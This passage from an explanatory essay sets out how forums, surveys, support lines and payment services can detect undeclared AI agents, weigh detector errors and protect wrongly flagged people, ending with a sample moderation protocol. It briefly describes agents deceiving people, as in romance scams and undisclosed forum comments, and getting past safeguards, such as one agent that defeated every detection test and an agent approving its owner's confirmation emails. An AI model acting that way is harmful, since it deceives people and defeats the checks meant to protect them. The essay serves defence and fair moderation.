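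The second test flags about 90 of the 95 agents and 25 of the 495 people. The forum now misses ten agents instead of five, because it acts only when both tests flag an account. If it acted when either test flagged an account, it would miss almost no agents, but it would flag 965 people, and only 9% of the flagged accounts would be agents.

All this assumes that the tests make their mistakes independently, so that a flag from the first test doesn't make a flag from the second more likely among people, or among agents. If the second test flagged 30% of the people the first wrongly flagged, 149 people would fail both, and only 38% of those flagged twice would be agents. If the second test always agreed with the first, that share would stay at 16%.

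Pairs of real detectors differ in how often they make the same mistakes. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran two detectors on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, when AI had written almost nothing on the web. They used Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is, and a free version of Pangram. Both detectors wrongly flagged 5,278 of the pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent.

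The misses of two detectors from Pangram's developer overlapped much more. On one collection of AI texts, the commercial version missed 36% of the texts that the free version missed, but only 4% of those that the free version caught. Visokay and colleagues left the commercial version out of their main estimate because using both would "count the same evidence twice."

Medicine has the same problem. *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (2026) examined two ultrasound markers that often gave the same wrong answer. Both were positive in an estimated 2.6% of healthy patients, compared with the 0.4% expected if the markers were independent. Both were also positive in 28% of sick patients, compared with an expected 12%. A double positive therefore multiplied the odds of disease by about 11, rather than the roughly 30 expected under independence.

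Even very different tests can wrongly flag the same person if one habit affects both. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017) reports that a Twitter bot detector mistook some people for bots, including unusually active users, people who wrote in several languages, and accounts that passed on posts from other apps. A translator who publishes everything in two languages through a scheduling app could fail both a text test and a timing test for the same innocent reason.

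A new observation gives a better second signal. For example, a moderator can ask why a member recommended a particular product, then follow up on the answer. Schnell argues that such questions can draw out evidence that a finished text doesn't contain. A capable agent may also answer well, so a good answer doesn't prove that the member is human, but the questions give a wrongly flagged person a chance to explain.

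### The cost of each mistake

How sure a screener needs to be depends on what each mistake would cost. Let F be the cost of acting against a person and M the cost of letting an agent through. Acting is worthwhile when the probability that the account is an agent exceeds

F / (F + M)

The costs below are invented, and only their ratio matters.

| Setting and response | Cost of acting on a person | Cost of missing an agent | Act above |
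|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: drop the answers | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Support chat: end the conversation | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| Payment request: phone the customer first | 1 | 2,500 | 0.04% |

In a survey, a single flag is enough reason to drop a response, because a researcher who drops a real person's answers has to recruit someone else, while an agent's answers can distort the findings. Zhang and colleagues showed this distortion by asking participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed the flagged responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. Some of the flagged responses may have come from people who pasted in a chatbot's answers, but a researcher would want to drop those too.

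Refusing to pay a participant should require much stronger evidence than excluding their answers, because it takes wages from a person who may have done nothing wrong. A researcher can exclude doubtful answers and still pay for them.

**The support chat.** A company that ends a chat with a real customer may leave them without heating or a refund. Answering an agent usually costs the company little, and the agent may be acting for a customer with a genuine complaint. Even two independent flags, at 78%, don't justify ending the chat.

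Customers also have to guess whether a company's agent is human. From January 1, 2027, Californians will be able to demand a human customer service agent, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). The company will have to provide one within 15 minutes or schedule a conversation within one business day. Customers will then be able to ask for a human without first proving that they were talking to software.

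For the payment request, the relevant probability is that an unauthorised agent sent it. If this is 1% before any test, it is still 0.05% after the request passes, which is above the threshold. The company should therefore phone every customer, whatever the test result.

People disagree about which error is worse. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (2019) describes a survey of users of Botometer, an Indiana University tool for spotting bots on Twitter. Occasional users worried more about people being mistaken for bots, while frequent users worried more about missed bots. Moderators spend much of their time on bots, so they may choose a lower threshold than their members would. A forum should let members comment on the threshold before it takes effect.

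### Matching the response to the confidence

Each response needs its own threshold, because a wrong ban hurts a person far more than a wrong request for information.

**Label.** A label can state a fact or a suspicion. Reddit's "[App]" label states that an account uses automation, and developers can register their apps to receive it, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. X has been testing a label based on suspicion, an automatic tag for posts that AI may have generated, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*.

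A public "probably AI" tag is an accusation, even though labelling seems like the mildest response. If the forum in the example tagged every flagged account, 495 of the 590 tags would be on accounts run by people. A forum should keep suspicions in the moderators' private notes and reserve public labels for agents whose operators declare them or whose records clearly show automation.

When a result is uncertain, a protocol can limit how often the account posts. A limit of a few posts per day barely affects most members but greatly reduces what a spammer can do. Moltbook's limits on new accounts worked this way without anyone having to judge who was behind them. A limit does not stop an agent that posts one persuasive comment a day.

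When a result is uncertain, a protocol should ask for confirmation. Reddit asks accounts that show signs of automation to prove that a person is present, using Face ID or a passkey (a login key stored on the user's device). Accounts that fail may face restrictions, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*.

The value of this step depends heavily on how many real people fail it. Suppose the forum sends such a request to all 590 flagged accounts and 70% of the agents fail. If 2% of the people also fail, the failures are about 67 agents and 10 people, so 87% are agents. If 20% of the people fail because they have an old phone, miss the message or refuse a face scan, the failures include 99 people and the share of agents drops to 40%.

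**Limiting the action.** A forum can hold an account's links or private messages for review and leave the rest of the account alone. The restriction has to stay confined to the part of the account with the problem. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) describes a complaint from the developer Ed Andersen, who said that a freeze on his Google Payments account had also stopped his advertising income and kept his YouTube channel from earning money. He argued that Google should block only the service with the problem.

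X removed 42,000 AI chatbot accounts in a campaign against automated replies, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). Even if 99% of those removals were correct, 420 would be mistakes. Removal also takes away the easiest way to correct an error, because the account holder can no longer write to anyone on the site. Suspending an account keeps its history and protects the channel just as well during an appeal.

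### Limits that apply to everyone

The payment example suggests a way to avoid relying on detection. Loosemore proposes spending caps, fresh confirmations and receipts, which apply no matter who makes the request, as well as a way to undo the action.

A protocol can apply such limits without accusing anyone. They also work against human thieves, and a better language model doesn't make a spending cap easier to exceed. But the confirmation has to reach the person by a route the agent can't use, because an agent with access to its owner's mailbox could open a confirmation email and click "yes".

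If a service asks customers to confirm every payment and 1% of requests are bogus, 99 out of 100 confirmations interrupt a customer who meant to pay. Customers may learn to approve them without reading, so a service should save confirmations for unusual payments and new recipients.

The approach fails when the harm is in the conversation itself. A romance scammer's agent may spend weeks winning someone's trust before it mentions money. A spending cap might protect the victim's savings, but nothing would undo the weeks of deception. The undisclosed AI comments on r/changemyview were also ordinary forum posts, with no action that a service could cap or reverse.

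Political debate is exposed in the same way. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* compared answers from the BBC programme *Question Time* with imitations by a language model. Participants, who believed that every answer came from the show, judged the imitations better than the real answers, even on authenticity. Someone who reads such an imitation may change their mind at once, without taking any step that a service could ask them to confirm.

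High volume is another problem, and Loosemore concedes that his procedure won't fully solve it. He cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. Each objection may have been legitimate, so no limit on a single action would have stopped them. He notes that the known cases involve people using AI rather than agents filing on their own.

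For harm of this kind, a channel still needs disclosure rules, posting limits and moderators who judge what a message says.

### People wrongly treated as bots

On November 28, 2026, Google disabled the account of Noah Dunnagan, a software developer who had been trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, Google's coding tool. In its notice, Google said the account "might have been created by a computer program or a bot", according to Ammon News' *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake*. Dunnagan later explained that starting a trial after a long period of inactivity had set off Google's fraud detection, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake*.

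Google restored the account within a day and called the suspension "a mistake on our part". But by then millions of people had seen Dunnagan's post about it, and a Google DeepMind employee had publicly promised to fix the problem. Sharma notes that most people in this position have only the appeal form. Google has since said it will let more users recover accounts themselves with a code sent by text message.

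A successful appeal doesn't always last. In September 2026 the social network Truth Social banned the news site Bureaucracy Times as a bot, then reinstated it on appeal and blamed a bug. Bureaucracy Times posted that explanation at 11:52 a.m. on September 7, and Truth Social banned it again at 11:53. The news site won a second appeal the next day. Bureaucracy Times' *Truth Social’s Bots Keep Banning Us for Being a Bot* (2026) reports that the two replies were nearly identical and didn't indicate whether a person had reviewed either case. Truth Social could have prevented the second ban by recording the first appeal's result where its detection software would check it.

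Other people get stuck before they reach an appeal. Spiegel (2026), in *𝕏 に人間と認められなかったので活動を停止します*, describes how a Japanese blogger lost access to X, which they had only used in a web browser. When they signed in again, X asked them to prove they were human by opening its phone app. They installed the app on a tablet, which then asked for biometric identification, and they gave up. They couldn't close the account either, because that required signing in. This may have been a different check from the liveness check Hutchinson describes.

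X might count this blogger as a bot that failed the check. If a protocol records refusals as failures, estimates of the number of agents and of the protocol's success in catching them will both be too high.

A person mistaken for an AI in conversation has no formal decision to appeal. Slashdot's *Call center workers are tired of being mistaken for AI* quotes a Bloomberg report in which Seth, a US call center worker, said callers asked him about once a week whether he was an AI. One caller questioned him for around 20 minutes, including about the fishing rod he used. *Angry Callers Accusing Real Customer Support Staff of Being AI* (Landymore) reports that other callers shout at staff and hang up.

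These cases can't show how often such mistakes happen. Dunnagan had a large audience, and Bureaucracy Times and the blogger had websites of their own. Someone who loses an account and has nowhere else to write about it is unlikely to appear in any report.

Appeals need human reviewers. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that people whose Facebook or Instagram accounts Meta deleted by mistake could often appeal only to more AI. An appeal system that runs the same kind of analysis on the same data may repeat the original error, for the same reasons that related tests combine poorly. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), which presents a new text detector, recommends human review and evidence from outside the detector for any judgment about misconduct.

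### Testing a protocol before relying on it

A forum can measure false alarms on posts its members wrote before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) did this with old university application essays, which GPTZero and Pangram rarely labelled as AI. But also counting "mixed" results and accepting lower confidence raised GPTZero's false alarm rate about tenfold. The forum should therefore test with the exact settings it plans to use.

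A detector's average false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Visokay and colleagues set the free Pangram detector to flag 1% of human text in a standard collection. At that setting, it flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of bilingual pages from the same period. The detector in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* had a target rate of 5% for human texts in English but flagged 11.8% of those in Spanish.

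Adjusting a bad detector's threshold can protect people from false accusations, but it can't make the detector useful. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested freely available detectors on Kazakh and reports the worst false-alarm rate, with one detector flagging 81.4% of passages written by people. With thresholds reset to allow only 1% false alarms on Kazakh text, none of the detectors caught more than 1.3% of the AI passages.

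False alarm rates also differ between professional groups. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) reports that Botometer, at its usual threshold, labelled 12% of Nobel laureates, 18% of Reuters journalists and 36% of staff at the German news agency dpa as bots. A forum should at least compare the rates for new and old members, heavy and occasional posters, and people who write in different languages. Each group needs enough members, because even if a test flags none of 60 people, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 5%.

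The hit rate is harder to measure because a forum doesn't know which of its accounts belong to agents, but it can plant some agents of its own. To do this with consent, it could tell members that test agents will post sometime in the next three months, let anyone opt out by staying in areas the agents don't enter, and identify every agent afterwards. The agents should stick to harmless topics and never invent personal experiences. The announcement may make members more suspicious, but it won't affect screening done by software.

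The planted agents should differ from those the test's developers used. The free Pangram detector's hit rate fell from 90% to 73% when Visokay and colleagues left out English AI texts from the same collection as its training data. Some agents should come from builders who know the protocol, since one such builder's agent defeated every test that Zhang and colleagues could try on it. Twenty agents are enough to expose a bad test but too few to confirm a good one, because if a test catches 19 of them, its true hit rate could be anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%.

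**The real base rate.** With both error rates, a forum can run the test silently on all its accounts and estimate how many are agents:

base rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

In the opening example the test flags 5.9% of accounts, so the estimated share of agents is (5.9 − 5) / (95 − 5), or 1%. A small error in the false alarm rate can change this estimate substantially. If the true false alarm rate is 4%, the estimate rises to 2.1%, and if it is 5.9%, there may be no agents. A forum that finds few flags beyond its expected false alarms should report a range that includes zero.

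A detector's test results go out of date when new AI models are released or the detector changes. Botometer labelled 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots in one test and 0.4% in May 2019. A forum should save its sample of known people and retest the detector on it after every such change, along with new planted agents built on the latest models.

### A specimen protocol

The following illustration, for a moderated forum with 10,000 accounts, is invented, and its numbers are starting points for discussion. If the forum's records and text tests were independent and as good as those in the example, about 115 accounts would reach the second row of the table, including 25 that belong to people.

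1. **Permitted use.** Agents may post from accounts that carry an "AI agent" label and name an operator who answers messages. Members may use AI to translate or correct their own posts.
2. **Limits for everyone.** New accounts may post three times a day in their first week. A moderator approves any private message to more than ten strangers.
3. **Conduct first.** Moderators deal with spam, fraud and abuse under the ordinary rules, whoever wrote it.
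4. **Evidence.** Moderators may use account records (including timing), text totalling at least 300 words, and answers to their questions. Two signals of the same kind count as one. A denial or a missing credential counts for nothing.
5. **Responses to a suspected undeclared agent.**

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| One kind | A moderator reads recent posts and may ask the member privately. Other members see nothing. |
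| Two kinds | The account may post three times a day. The member chooses how to confirm that they write the posts: a short call, a credential plus a written explanation, or another method that the moderator accepts. |
| Two kinds, and no confirmation after 14 days | A moderator approves each post. The member can still read the forum, download their posts and close the account. |
| The operator admits it, or the records have no other reasonable explanation | The operator chooses between a label and closing the account. Moderators remove the account if the operator refuses both or hides an agent again. |

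6. **Appeals.** A moderator who took no part in the decision replies within three days, explains the evidence and considers something other than the original score. After a successful appeal, the same signal can't trigger a response for a year.
7. **Records.** Moderators log the evidence, the response and any appeal, and delete private data after 90 days unless an appeal is open.
8. **Testing.** Every three months, and after each major model release, the forum tests 60 known people from each main language group and 20 planted agents. It publishes both error rates and stops using any signal in a group where it flags more than three of the 60 people.
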